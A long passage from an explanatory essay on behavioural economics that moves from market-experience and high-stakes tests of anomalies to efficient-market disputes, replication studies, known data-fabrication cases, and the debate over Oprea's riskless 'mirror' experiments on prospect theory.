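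The other defence of markets is that people learn by trading in them. John List, an American economist, tested this at a sports card show, where he could find people with very different amounts of trading experience. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he described giving visitors one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia for filling in a questionnaire, then offering to swap it for the other. He assigned the items at random, so about half the visitors should have wanted to swap, as with the coffee mugs.

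Among the professional dealers, 45 per cent swapped, as did 47 per cent of the ordinary collectors who made at least six trades a month. Only 7 per cent of the less experienced collectors did. The endowment effect was very strong in this last group and statistically undetectable in the other two.

People who feel no attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, in which case trading would not have changed them. List tried to settle this in 2011 by giving a randomly chosen group of inexperienced people practice in trading, and they became more willing to swap.

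List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, extended the test to more than 375 people and to everyday goods (mugs and chocolate bars). Prospect theory described the choices of inexperienced people well, while those with intense market experience behaved largely as the rational-actor model predicts. Skill in trading cards carried over to goods that card dealers do not trade. List also found that experience mainly affected people as sellers, making them more willing to give up what they had. This fits earlier evidence that the gap between buying and selling prices comes mostly from owners.

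List's experiments are the best evidence that markets can remove an anomaly, partly because he ran them in an existing market. But six trades a month, usually kept up for years, is far more practice than most people get at selling anything. List also reported in a 2002 article that people who saw only one of two bundles would pay more for ten good cards than for the same ten with three poor ones added, and that professional dealers made this mistake too.

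Most of the evidence that anomalies fade with practice concerns the gap between buying and selling prices. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that when people considered an irrelevant number before naming a price, it kept affecting their valuations in repeated markets. Economists still have no good explanation of how trading teaches people to part with their possessions, so they cannot easily predict which other errors it would correct.

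### Higher stakes and more practice

Defenders of the rational-actor model usually argued that people would choose rationally given both high stakes and practice. Thaler objects that the two seldom occur together outside the laboratory. A household buys milk perhaps twice a week and soon learns how much it needs, but it buys few houses and saves for retirement only once.

In an unpublished experiment, Thaler and Kahneman tested learning in a very simple game. Business students circled any five numbers on a form with two rows, Heads and Tails, each numbered from 1 to 20. The experimenter tossed a coin and drew a numbered chip from the envelope for that side. A correct guess paid $2 on Heads and $3 on Tails, so the students should have circled only Tails. About half did. The rest split their guesses, most often with three on Tails and two on Heads. Over nine more rounds, paid immediately in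 cash, one student switched to circling only Tails and another stopped.

But the students had little reason to learn. Each number circled on Heads was worth 5 cents on average and each on Tails 7.5 cents, so the most common mixture cost a student only 5 cents a round. The game is better evidence that people keep making mistakes that cost them little, as Akerlof and Yellen assumed, than that they cannot learn from expensive ones.

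Testing whether people make mistakes when a lot of money is at stake is expensive, unless the experiment is run where a given sum buys more. For *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students received nothing for good answers, some a standard laboratory payment and some a payment 100 times larger, worth more than a month's income. The four tasks tested whether students ignore base rates (as in the engineers and lawyers problem), let an irrelevant number influence their estimates, fail to reason through hypothetical possibilities, or give the tempting but wrong answer to a trick question.

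With the very high payment, students took 40 per cent longer to answer, so they were trying harder, but their answers improved slightly or not at all. Experts surveyed by Enke and colleagues had predicted a larger improvement. The gains were greatest where effort could replace a hasty first answer, but the money did not come close to removing the bias in any of the four tasks.

This agrees with Grether and Plott's finding that payment made preference reversals more common, and the stakes here were much higher. But when a month's income depends on a decision outside the laboratory, people can wait a week, ask a friend or pay an adviser, and the students in Nairobi could do none of these. The friend or adviser might also make the same mistake.

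### Where the defences hold

The appeal to higher stakes has fared worst of the four defences. Money makes people more careful, which helps if they already know how to solve the problem. The appeal to practice has done better, at least for the endowment effect, but practice requires frequent decisions and quick feedback. An economist can therefore use the rational-actor model with some confidence for dealers in cards or households buying milk, and with much less for people choosing a pension.

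Random errors cancel only if they are unrelated and each affects the total proportionally. Heuristics and slow responses to a common shock violate the first condition. Haltiwanger and Waldman's work on average forecasts shows how the second can fail even when people's errors are unrelated.

The same number of irrational people can matter much more in one market than in another. A rational majority corrects part of their error when people gain by doing less of what others do more of (strategic substitutes), but adds to it when people have a strong incentive to do what others do (strategic complements). When people overvalue something and its price is too high as a result, rational traders need a way to bet against them to correct it. Mistakes that benefit a seller can persist even under intense competition if customers do not compare offers.

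The as-if argument is only as strong as the other three, because people behave as if they optimised only where something makes them do so. Friedman accepted that a theory should state where its assumptions work. Most users of the rational-actor model had left this out, and the theorists of 1985 supplied a good part of it. Behavioural findings are a small correction when a small group forecasts badly in a wheat market, but they can determine most of what happens when firms set prices by watching each other after a monetary shock.

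Thaler and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that imperfect traders survive and influence prices even in stock markets, where the model should be most likely to hold. Traders there get frequent practice and rapid feedback, a cheap share attracts buyers, and short selling is often possible. Thaler and Mullainathan's explanation is that limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks of betting against a wrong price, hold back better-informed traders.

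## What happened when the argument reached financial markets?

The stock market was the hardest place to show that individual mistakes affect prices, because the stakes are high and traders get practice and can bet against mistakes. Its prices are also public, so anyone can compare them with what happened later. If the rational-actor model failed there, economists could hardly blame low stakes or lack of practice.

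### The efficient-market hypothesis

The efficient-market hypothesis, associated above all with Eugene Fama of Chicago, holds that the prices of financial assets properly reflect all available information. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) note that it implies both that investors cannot easily earn more than a normal return and that prices are right, meaning that a share costs what its future payments are worth. The second implication matters more for the wider economy, because when prices are wrong, firms with overpriced shares attract too much capital.

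The usual argument for the hypothesis relies on arbitrage, which means buying something and immediately selling it elsewhere for more. In an example from Chicago Booth, if gold costs $100 an ounce in London and $150 in New York, traders will buy in London and sell in New York until the gap closes. Informed traders should correct share prices in the same way.

Nobody can observe the right price of a share. Suppose the shares of small companies return 12 per cent a year and those of large companies 8 per cent. Investors may be neglecting small companies, or small companies may be riskier and investors may require the extra four percentage points for holding them. To choose between these explanations, an economist needs a model of how much return investors require for each risk, so any test of the market also tests the model. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem and concluded in 1991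 that "market efficiency per se is not testable".

The standard model of risk made matters worse. In the capital asset pricing model, a share's average return depends only on its beta, which measures how strongly the share moves with the whole market. *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume* (Barberis, 2018), a review by a Yale economist who builds behavioural models himself, reports that shares with high betas do not earn higher average returns, which clearly contradicts the model. A defender of efficiency could therefore always blame an anomaly on the model of risk, often with good reason.

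### Prices that move too much

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested the simplest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which investors always require the same return and a share's price is their best forecast of the total value of its future dividends, each discounted for the time until it is paid. Shiller took the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979 and the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, removed inflation and long-run growth, and used the dividends firms later paid to calculate what each index had really been worth.

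A good forecast should vary less than the thing it forecasts. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 80 or 120, with equal chances, and investors have a clue that is right three times in four. When the clue is good, they should pay 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110, and when it is bad, 90. The value lies 20 away from its average and the price only 10. In general, because the errors of a good forecast are unrelated to the forecast itself,

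variance of value = variance of price + variance of error

which here is 400 = 100 + 300. No variance can be negative, so the price can never vary more than the value.

Actual prices varied far more than this limit allowed. By standard deviation, the Standard and Poor's index varied more than five times as much as its value with hindsight, and the Dow Jones about thirteen times as much. Even in the Great Depression, Standard and Poor's dividends were well below their long-run path only in 1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938, by 10 to 25 per cent. The crash of 1929 to 1932 was far larger than this shortfall could justify.

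Critics objected that managers smooth dividends, so the historical record understates how uncertain investors were about them. A more lasting objection is to the assumption that investors always require the same return. A share that will pay $5 a year for ever is worth $100 to investors who require 5 per cent and $125 to those who require 4, so its price can rise by a quarter without any news about dividends.

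Later work, Barberis explains, showed that when share prices are high relative to dividends, dividends do not go on to grow faster, but returns over the following years are lower. Investors may sensibly accept lower returns when the world seems safer, or they may be too optimistic. Shiller's test can't distinguish between these explanations, though it did rule out the simple model. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated the test with data from 1963 to 2018 and found the excess movement still strong but about a third smaller.

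### Losers that beat winners

Shiller had found that prices moved too much but had not tied this to any particular mistake. De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, started from one that Kahneman and Tversky had found in their subjects, who gave too much weight to a vivid description and too little to base rates. If investors treat a run of bad news in the same way, they will push a company's share price too low, and it should later recover.

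De Bondt and Thaler used monthly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1926 to 1982. In each of 16 separate three-year periods they picked the 35 shares that had done worst relative to the market and the 35 that had done best, then followed both groups for the next three years. The losers beat the market by an average of 19.6 per cent, while the winners fell behind it by about 5 per cent. The sample favoured large, established firms, so small companies could not easily explain the result. De Bondt and Thaler believed theirs was the first study to predict a new market anomaly from a behavioural principle.

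Critics soon offered other explanations. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) noted that some economists attributed the gap to the losers' higher risk and smaller size, and that the losers beat the winners only in January, which would not be expected from overreaction. In *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991), Chopra, Lakonishok and Ritter adjusted for size and beta and still found that extreme losers beat extreme winners by 5 to 10 per cent a year over five years. But the effect was much stronger among small firms, where trading against it costs more.

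### Subtracting Palm from 3Com

Economists can avoid the joint-hypothesis problem when two shares are claims to the same thing, because both should have the same price, whatever the right price is. Lamont and Thaler found such a case from March 2000. 3Com, a profitable maker of computer networking equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held.

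Palm closed at $95.06 that day. The Palm shares that came with one 3Com share were therefore worth

1.525 × $95.06 = $145

so 3Com should have cost at least $145, plus the value of its own business and more than $10 a share in cash. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. Subtracting Palm leaves

$81.81 − $145 = −$63

for everything else 3Com owned. With about 350 million 3Com shares in existence, that comes to minus $22 billion. Newspapers discussed the discrepancy the next day, yet it lasted for months.

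A trader could in principle have bought 100 shares of 3Com, sold about 150 borrowed Palm shares and repaid the loan with the Palm shares that 3Com later distributed. But with only 5 per cent of Palm in public hands, there were few shares to borrow, and lenders charged a great deal. Lamont and Thaler argued that short-selling costs explained why nobody corrected the price, but that the mispricing also required investors willing to pay too much for Palm. They found 18 similar cases from 1996 to 2000, including six, all in technology, that clearly implied a negative value for the parent's other business. These cases are too few to show how often ordinary shares are mispriced, but mispricing would be much harder to prove for other shares.

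Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, dispute that the price was irrational. They argue that a Palm share held by 3Com was worth less than a traded one, because the owner of a traded share could earn fees by lending it to short sellers, whereas 3Com could not lend its Palm shares and might have cancelled the plan to distribute them.

Unless 3Com's other business had a negative value, a Palm share held by 3Com was worth at most $81.81 ÷ 1.525, or about $54, which is 44 per cent below the traded price. To explain this gap, Cherkes and colleagues report lending fees of 25 to 60 per cent a year. Over the nine months to December these come to 19 to 45 per cent of the price, so their explanation needs either the highest fees or considerable doubt about the distribution. They have some evidence for such doubt, because in an earlier study of 84 companies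 with negative implied values, the prices never converged in 30 per cent of cases.

Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge one remaining puzzle. Somebody had to hold the traded Palm shares without earning the lending fee, although 3Com looked like a cheaper way to own Palm. They suggest that these investors were pessimistic about the distribution. Lamont and Thaler would probably call them irrational, a word they apply to anyone who forgoes money to hold a particular share. Both sides accept that traders had no free profit to collect, as market efficiency implies. They disagree about its second implication, that prices are right.

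### Why informed traders hold back

Most mispriced shares are easier to borrow than Palm's were. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1997 why informed traders might still not bet against them. The people who understand a mispricing, such as hedge fund managers, mostly invest other people's money.

Suppose a manager invests all $100 million of her clients' money in a share that costs $15 and is worth $20. Then pessimistic investors become more pessimistic and the price falls to $12, though nothing has changed at the company. The opportunity is now better, since a return to $20 would bring a gain of 67 per cent instead of 33. But the fund has lost $20 million. The clients can't tell an unlucky manager from a bad one, and many ask for their money back. To pay them, she has to sell at $12, which pushes the price down further.

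Borrowing makes this worse. If she had also borrowed $100 million, the same fall would have cost her $40 million, and the lender might have demanded repayment. A manager who foresees this will buy less at $15, so the price stays too low. Informed traders may even have to withdraw just when prices are furthest from their proper values.

Barberis describes other risks. The manager may be right that a share is worth $20 and still lose money if bad news about the company then reduces its value to $10. If she buys General Motors and sells Ford short, she is protected against some bad news about the car industry, but not against bad news about General Motors alone. She can also lose money by betting against an overpriced share while it is still rising, so she may wait until enough other funds have noticed that it is overpriced.

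Defenders of efficient markets also argued, in a version of Friedman's natural selection argument, that irrational investors lose their money and disappear from the market. But these investors can take years or decades to lose much of their wealth, many have salaries to replace what they lose, and new investors arrive every year.

According to Barberis, most financial economists in the late 1980s still thought that irrational investors could not have much effect on prices, but by 2018 many, if not most, accepted that they could. They still disputed the size of the effect. Behavioural finance also gained an institutional base in 1991, when Shiller and Thaler founded a group for it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists. They ran the group for 24 years, and then Barberis took over.

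### Fama's reply and a shared prize

Fama answered the behavioural economists in 1998 by pointing out that investors seemed to overreact to news about as often as they underreacted, which is what chance would produce in an efficient market. He added that most long-run anomalies tended to disappear when researchers made reasonable changes to their methods. Like Friedman, he asked critics for a rival theory that could predict both kinds of error.

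De Bondt and Thaler added up monthly returns, a method that can overstate what investors earn. If a share rises from $1.00 to $1.25 and falls back again, it gains 25 per cent and then loses 20 per cent, so the sum grows by 5 points although the owner has gained nothing. Jennifer Conrad and Gautam Kaul pointed out in 1993 that many past losers are low-priced shares with large percentage swings of this kind. Other economists replied that Conrad and Kaul's own procedure had introduced a bias.

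Chance is a poor explanation for patterns that reappear in new data. Shares that have done well over the past six to twelve months tend to keep doing well (momentum), but over three to five years the pattern tends to reverse. Barberis reports both patterns in other countries' stock markets and in government bonds, currencies and commodities. Researchers have published more than a hundred supposed predictors of returns, though, and some are surely accidents. In one study, predictors grew weaker after publication, especially where they were easy to trade on. Mispricing explains this better than the alternatives do, because an accidental pattern should vanish everywhere and a fair reward for risk should not shrink when people learn of it.

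Behavioural economists took longer to explain when investors overreact and when they underreact. One clue came from a 1960s experiment. One urn holds 700 blue chips and 300 green ones, and another holds the reverse. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the urns, and eight are blue. People usually estimate a 70 to 80 per cent chance that the chips came from the mostly blue urn, but by Bayes's rule it is 97 per cent. They react too little to strong evidence, whereas people who read about the engineers and lawyers reacted too much to weak evidence. Recent studies find the same difference in other settings, though Barberis (2025), in *Behavioral Finance at 40*, still considers the problem open.

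Fama and other critics also expected behavioural finance to lack discipline, with researchers proposing a new bias for every anomaly. Barberis (2023), in *The Chicago School of Finance at 125*, argues that they were wrong, because most of the field's work relies on three ideas: investors project recent trends too far into the future, they are overconfident, and they judge gains and losses as prospect theory describes. He allows that Fama's warning may be why the field stayed disciplined.

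In 2013 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences divided the Nobel prize in economics between Fama, Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, Fama's colleague at Chicago. Fama had shown that share prices are very hard to predict over days and weeks, and Shiller had shown that they are partly predictable over several years. Hansen had developed a statistical method for testing theories of asset prices that does not require a complete model of the economy.

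Fama and Shiller, who shared the prize, agreed that high prices predict low returns but disagreed about the cause. Fama and Kenneth French had reported the pattern in 1988. Fama continued to question whether bubbles exist, since it is rarely possible to know a share's correct price. Barberis proposes identifying bubbles by signs anyone can check, such as a sharp rise and fall in price, heavy trading and widespread warnings that the asset is overvalued. American technology shares in the late 1990s showed all six signs on his list.

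### Forty years on

Barberis wrote in a 2018 review that finance researchers seldom argued about whether markets are efficient, because the term "efficient" was too broad. Instead, they compared particular models, rational or behavioural, by how many facts each explained.

In one widely used model, some investors extrapolate, expecting the next price change to resemble recent ones, while others buy when a share costs less than it is worth. Suppose there are equal numbers of both, and the extrapolators give half the weight to the latest change, a quarter to the one before, and so on. Leaving aside the reward for risk, the price is then the share's value plus the change that extrapolators expect. If good news raises the value from 100 to 110, the price first rises to 110. Extrapolators now expect a further rise of 5, so the price goes to 115. It stays there for another period, then falls to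 112.50, 110 and 108.75 before settling back towards 110. News worth 10 has raised the price by as much as 15, producing momentum at first and a reversal later.

Another group of models starts from mistaken forecasts of company profits. Analysts' long-term forecasts are too high when share prices are high and too low when they are low. In one 2024 study, changes in these forecasts accounted for all of the extra return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets or profits. But analysts may be adjusting their forecasts to fit the price, in which case the forecasts would not explain prices or returns.

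Economists have also used prospect theory to explain why shares have returned over 5 percentage points a year more than American government bills, when a simple rational model predicts less than half a point. Investors who check their wealth once a year and strongly dislike losses would demand a large reward for holding shares. Barberis, Lawrence Jin and Baolian Wang found in 2021 that prospect theory helps to explain 14 of 23 prominent anomalies. Most researchers have not yet adopted a single model that combines realistic beliefs with realistic preferences. Barberis now thinks that loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities may have deeper psychological causes.

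One doubt about the extrapolation model is that investors' beliefs might affect their trading too little to move prices. Surveys find that investors expect high returns after prices have risen, but change their portfolios surprisingly little when their expectations change. Thesmar and Verner (2026), in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, conclude from seven decades of evidence that naive investors extrapolate past returns, while sophisticated ones are close to rational. Barahona, Cassella and Jansen (2026), in *Do Teams Alleviate or Exacerbate the Extrapolation Bias in the Stock Market?*, find that working in a team reduces the bias by 75 per cent among professional fund managers. How much extrapolators affect prices therefore depends on how much money they control and how readily they trade on their beliefs.

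## Have the findings held up, and do they show what they were taken to show?

Economists who explain share prices with prospect theory rely on experiments that psychologists ran with small groups, mostly of students. The results of such experiments may not hold up when they are repeated. In 2015 a team called the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36 per cent of the repetitions did.

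In *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics* (2016), Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments that two leading general journals had published between 2011 and 2014. Each time they recruited enough people for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If every original had measured its effect correctly, about 16 replications should have succeeded. Eleven did, and the effects averaged 66 per cent of their original size.

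Replications are likely to find somewhat smaller effects even when the effects are real, because journals prefer significant results and a small experiment tends to reach significance when luck has enlarged the measured effect. Studies of nudges (small changes in how options are presented) are selected in the same way. The 18 experiments were recent, so the classic anomalies needed separate tests.

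### Prospect theory in 19 countries

*Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) repeated 17 choices from the 1979 article with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting only the currencies and sums. Sixteen gave the same result as before. The theory depends on comparing answers across choices, for example between a certain 3,000 and a chance of 4,000, and then between the same prizes at a quarter of the odds. Twelve of 13 such comparisons held, though the effects were often smaller than in the 1970s. The money was imaginary, as in most of the original problems, so this study alone will not persuade an economist who distrusts unpaid answers.

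The disease problem has also held up. When Richard Klein and colleagues gave it to more than 6,000 people in 2014, the wording still changed their choices, though the effect was about half its original size.

The size of loss aversion is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 came from only 25 students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average at 1.96. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart looked only at risky choices, in far fewer studies, and got about 1.3. At 1.96, a typical person needs to stand to win roughly $200 to accept an even chance of losing $100, and at 1.3 roughly $130.

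Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is general. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that many demonstrations of it have other explanations. For example, a student who keeps her mug may simply prefer to do nothing. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues tested about 3,000 people in samples representative of the American population and found that around half gave losses *less* weight than gains. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored well on cognitive tests, which may be why students show so much of it. But Kellen Mrkva and colleagues studied 17,720 people in five samples and found loss aversion at every level of knowledge, with less of it among the more knowledgeable.

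These studies are hard to reconcile, and they used different samples and methods. Most groups studied are loss-averse on average, but a model that gives everyone the same loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 probably misdescribes a large part of the population.

### The anomalies revisited

In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Thaler used the phrase as the title of his 1992 collection of the "Anomalies" columns. In 2025 he and Alex Imas, a colleague at Chicago, published a new edition, for which they repeated the main experiment of each chapter.

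Essentially all of the anomalies held up, including preference reversals and the endowment effect, according to *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Thaler and a co-presenter. Thaler has an obvious interest in that result, but the two put their instructions and data online, so anyone can check it.

Much of the new material comes from outside the laboratory. In an interview with Heather Graci, *Behavioral Economics, Then and Now*, Imas called the move to real markets the field's biggest change in 30 years. Matt Lucky, who reviewed the book for the magazine ProMarket, picks out a study of takeovers in which two firms had competed to buy a third. The losing bidder's shares later did 24 per cent better than the winner's. In another study, the shares that professional fund managers bought did better than alternatives picked at random, but the managers would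 have done much better selling holdings at random than selling the ones they chose.

The seven experiments that failed in Camerer's test came from economics journals that followed the rules of experimental economics, such as publishing full instructions. Thaler and Imas are therefore too generous when they say that behavioural economics largely escaped the replication crisis because it adopted those rules. The older anomalies did better, perhaps because many researchers had already repeated them in the decades before the crisis.

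### Fabricated data

Two cases of fabrication hurt the reputation of behavioural science more than any failed replication. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage declared by car insurance customers. In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, showed that someone had made up the figures. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, yet none had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the article. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

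Two years later the bloggers reported signs of tampering in four articles by Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, including in another experiment from the 2012 article. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the misconduct.

The claim about signing at the top depended on this work, and the team that published the claim had already failed to reproduce the result in 2020. Allais's problem, preference reversals, prospect theory, framing, the mug experiments and the evidence from share prices do not depend on this work. Most of them appeared before either researcher's career began, and other teams have since repeated them.

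Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's 2003 finding that an irrelevant number can set what people will pay for something needs more care, because Ariely is one of its authors. Nobody has shown anything wrong with the data, but other economists later found much weaker effects, and their results are the better guide to the effect's size.

### Tastes or mistakes?

A finding can replicate and still be misinterpreted. Economists usually wrote prospect theory into a utility formula, which treated the dislike of losses as a preference. Over the past decade, a growing number have argued that many anomalies are instead errors people make when a problem is hard. The distinction matters because it affects whether people could benefit from advice. A woman who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 has chosen well if losses hurt her more than equal gains please her. But if she did so because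 she couldn't work out what the bet was worth, an adviser could help by explaining it.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people to value a gamble and say how sure they were of their valuation. Those who were less sure gave values that changed less as the odds changed. When Enke and Graeber made the odds harder to work out, people became less sure and their valuations changed even less with the odds. The same happened when people updated beliefs or forecast economic variables.

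Their explanation is that someone who doesn't trust her own calculation moves her answer towards the middle of the range. Suppose a prize is $25 and she moves 40 per cent of the way from her calculation to the midpoint, $12.50. She then says

0.6 × $2.50 + 0.4 × $12.50 = $6.50

for a 10 per cent chance, which is too much, and

0.6 × $22.50 + 0.4 × $12.50 = $18.50

for a 90 per cent chance, which is too little. With losses she would pay up to $6.50 to escape a 10 per cent chance of losing $25, but no more than $18.50 to escape a 90 per cent chance. These are the four tendencies that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1992, and she needs no taste for or against risk to show them.

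The idea also fits the urn experiment, in which people should be 97 per cent sure which urn the chips came from. Moving 40 per cent of the way from 97 to 50 gives 78 per cent, and most people said between 70 and 80. Enke and Graeber thus link biases that economists had treated as separate, although the movement of answers towards the middle does not by itself explain loss aversion.

### Gambles without risk

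Ryan Oprea, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested the idea by removing the risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under one payment rule, a computer opened a single box at random, which made the set a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $25. Under the other, the set paid the average of all 100 boxes, exactly $22.50. Oprea called this riskless version the gamble's "deterministic mirror". People marked the point on a list of rising sums at which they would rather have the cash than the boxes.

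No attitude to risk can justify valuing the mirror at anything but $22.50. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment overvalued mirrors when few boxes held money and undervalued them when most did. With losses, they made the opposite errors. The pattern was 97 per cent as strong for mirrors as for gambles.

Oprea also tested for loss aversion. In one task, half the boxes held a loss of $10 and half held a gain, and people said how large the gain must be before they would take the boxes instead of nothing. In the gamble version, they could lose $10. The mirror version paid the average of the boxes for certain, so a gain of $14 meant a payment of (14 − 10)/2, or $2. People still demanded clearly more than $10, and so turned down free money. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

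The people who strayed furthest from the average payoff with gambles also tended to stray furthest with mirrors. Only 14 per cent showed the pattern with gambles but not with mirrors, which is what everyone should do if the pattern comes from feelings about risk. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes is mistakes people make because valuing a gamble is laborious. Making the arithmetic easier barely changed the results, but when 113 undergraduates faced stakes five times as high, the pattern shrank for gambles and shrank more for mirrors, where loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong.

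### The dispute over the boxes

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied that most of Oprea's subjects had not understood the task. Three-quarters of the subjects got at least one practice question wrong. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly and still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn gave more detail on Data Colada and stressed that nobody suspected misconduct. About 21 per cent of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance, against about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Sohn (2025) proposed another test in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, and 55 per cent failed it with the mirrors.

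Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who clicks at random on a list from $0 to $25 will give an average answer of about $12.50, which is far too high for 10 full boxes and far too low for 90. She will do this with both gambles and mirrors, which could also explain why errors on the two are correlated.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the practice questions were meant to teach people the rules and had done so. Subjects could not continue until they answered correctly, and the share who made mistakes on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Oprea also objected that the critics had used the median, the middle answer, whereas the original article had used the mean.

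Suppose ten people value a mirror worth $2.50. Six say $2.50, three say $6 and one says $1.50. The median is right, but the mean is $3.45. Even among subjects who made no practice errors, about three-quarters of the wrong valuations were off in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea took this as evidence of a systematic shortcut. But on a list that runs to $25, there is far more room for error above $2.50 than below it, so this pattern does not rule out careless clicking.

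In a reply, Oprea accepted that random answers can produce the pattern, and said that the mirrors were meant to detect exactly this behaviour. If people click carelessly when they value mirrors, they probably do so when they value gambles too. The disagreement is therefore about how many careless answers there were in the experiments that established prospect theory.

The critics have the stronger case on this point. Earlier subjects were much more coherent than Oprea's, and the 1979 article asked people to choose between two options, not to name a value. In such a choice, people who answer at random pull an 80 per cent majority towards 50 per cent. Direct choices between mirrors would help to settle the matter, but two such tests disagree. George Wu, one of the critics, found that people treated mirrors and gambles very differently, while Ferdinand Vieider found almost no difference.

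Peter Wakker, a Dutch specialist in prospect theory, thinks both sides misjudged what was at stake. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he accepts that the pattern can appear without risk and argues that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the theory on general principles of perception, such as the way people judge temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They wrote in 1979 that it led to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker blames part of the confusion on the word "preference", which most economists use for whatever people choose and Oprea uses only for what is good for them. Oprea claims only to have supported one of two old readings of prospect theory, not to have refuted it.

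Oprea's results count against economists who treat the formula as a set of tastes that policy should respect, but they don't show that most of the behaviour in earlier experiments was error.

### Simple lotteries that fit no standard model

Oprea and the critics disagreed about the cause of a pattern that both assumed was real. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, found that part of the pattern does not hold in experiments that go beyond the gambles economists usually study.

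Each of their 800 participants compared a chance of $30 with a better chance of a smaller prize, and said how big the smaller prize had to be for the two to be equally good. The experiment covered 189 pairs of probabilities and produced 24,000 answers. In the table, the $30 prize is always 80 per cent as likely as the smaller one, the same ratio as in Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000. The third column is calculated from the 1992 formula with its original parameter values.

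| Chance of the smaller prize | Chance of $30 | Smaller prize predicted by prospect theory | Average answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 per cent | 80 per cent | $17.03 | $15.86 |
| 50 per cent | 40 per cent | $25.93 | $16.23 |
| 25 per cent | 20 per cent | $26.51 | $18.19 |
| 10 per cent | 8 per cent | $26.47 | $16.18 |
| 1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | $25.99 | $18.23 |

Prospect theory predicts the answers well in the top row, where one option is certain. It also predicts that they will jump by about $9 as soon as that option is no longer certain, but the actual answers hardly change. Expected utility's independence axiom implies that a person should give the same answer in every row, and this prediction is closer to the results.

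Expected utility theory also fails in another way. When a $30 prize was a tenth as likely as a smaller one, the average payoffs were equal if the smaller prize was $3. People wanted a smaller prize of $5 to $9 before they would give up the chance at $30, so they liked the long shot. When the $30 prize was nine-tenths as likely, the break-even prize was $27, but people settled for $18 to $23, so they were cautious. The usual assumption that each extra dollar is worth a little less implies caution in both cases. People seem to respond mainly to how likely one prize is compared with the other, and only slightly to how likely either is.

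Farres and colleagues took more trouble than most to rule out confusion. They left out everyone who failed any of three checks, about 12 per cent of participants, and the results hardly changed. According to the abstract that Roth (2026) reprinted in *Psychology and Economics at Stanford SITE*, the data largely fit a newer model called upside potential, which McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* after finding other regularities that no leading model explains. In this model people value a gamble at its average payoff plus a bonus, which is the total chance of winning something multiplied by an expected valuation of the winnings. For a chance q of a single prize x, the value is

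qx + q²κ(x)

where κ is a function that rises with the prize.

Enke and Graeber's account may explain part of the same data. When the smaller prize was certain, the average answer rose by only 60 cents for each extra dollar in the gamble's average payoff, as it would if people moved 40 per cent of the way towards the middle. But people also gave $12.74 for an even chance of $30, which is below both the midpoint and the average payoff, so something else must also have affected their answers.

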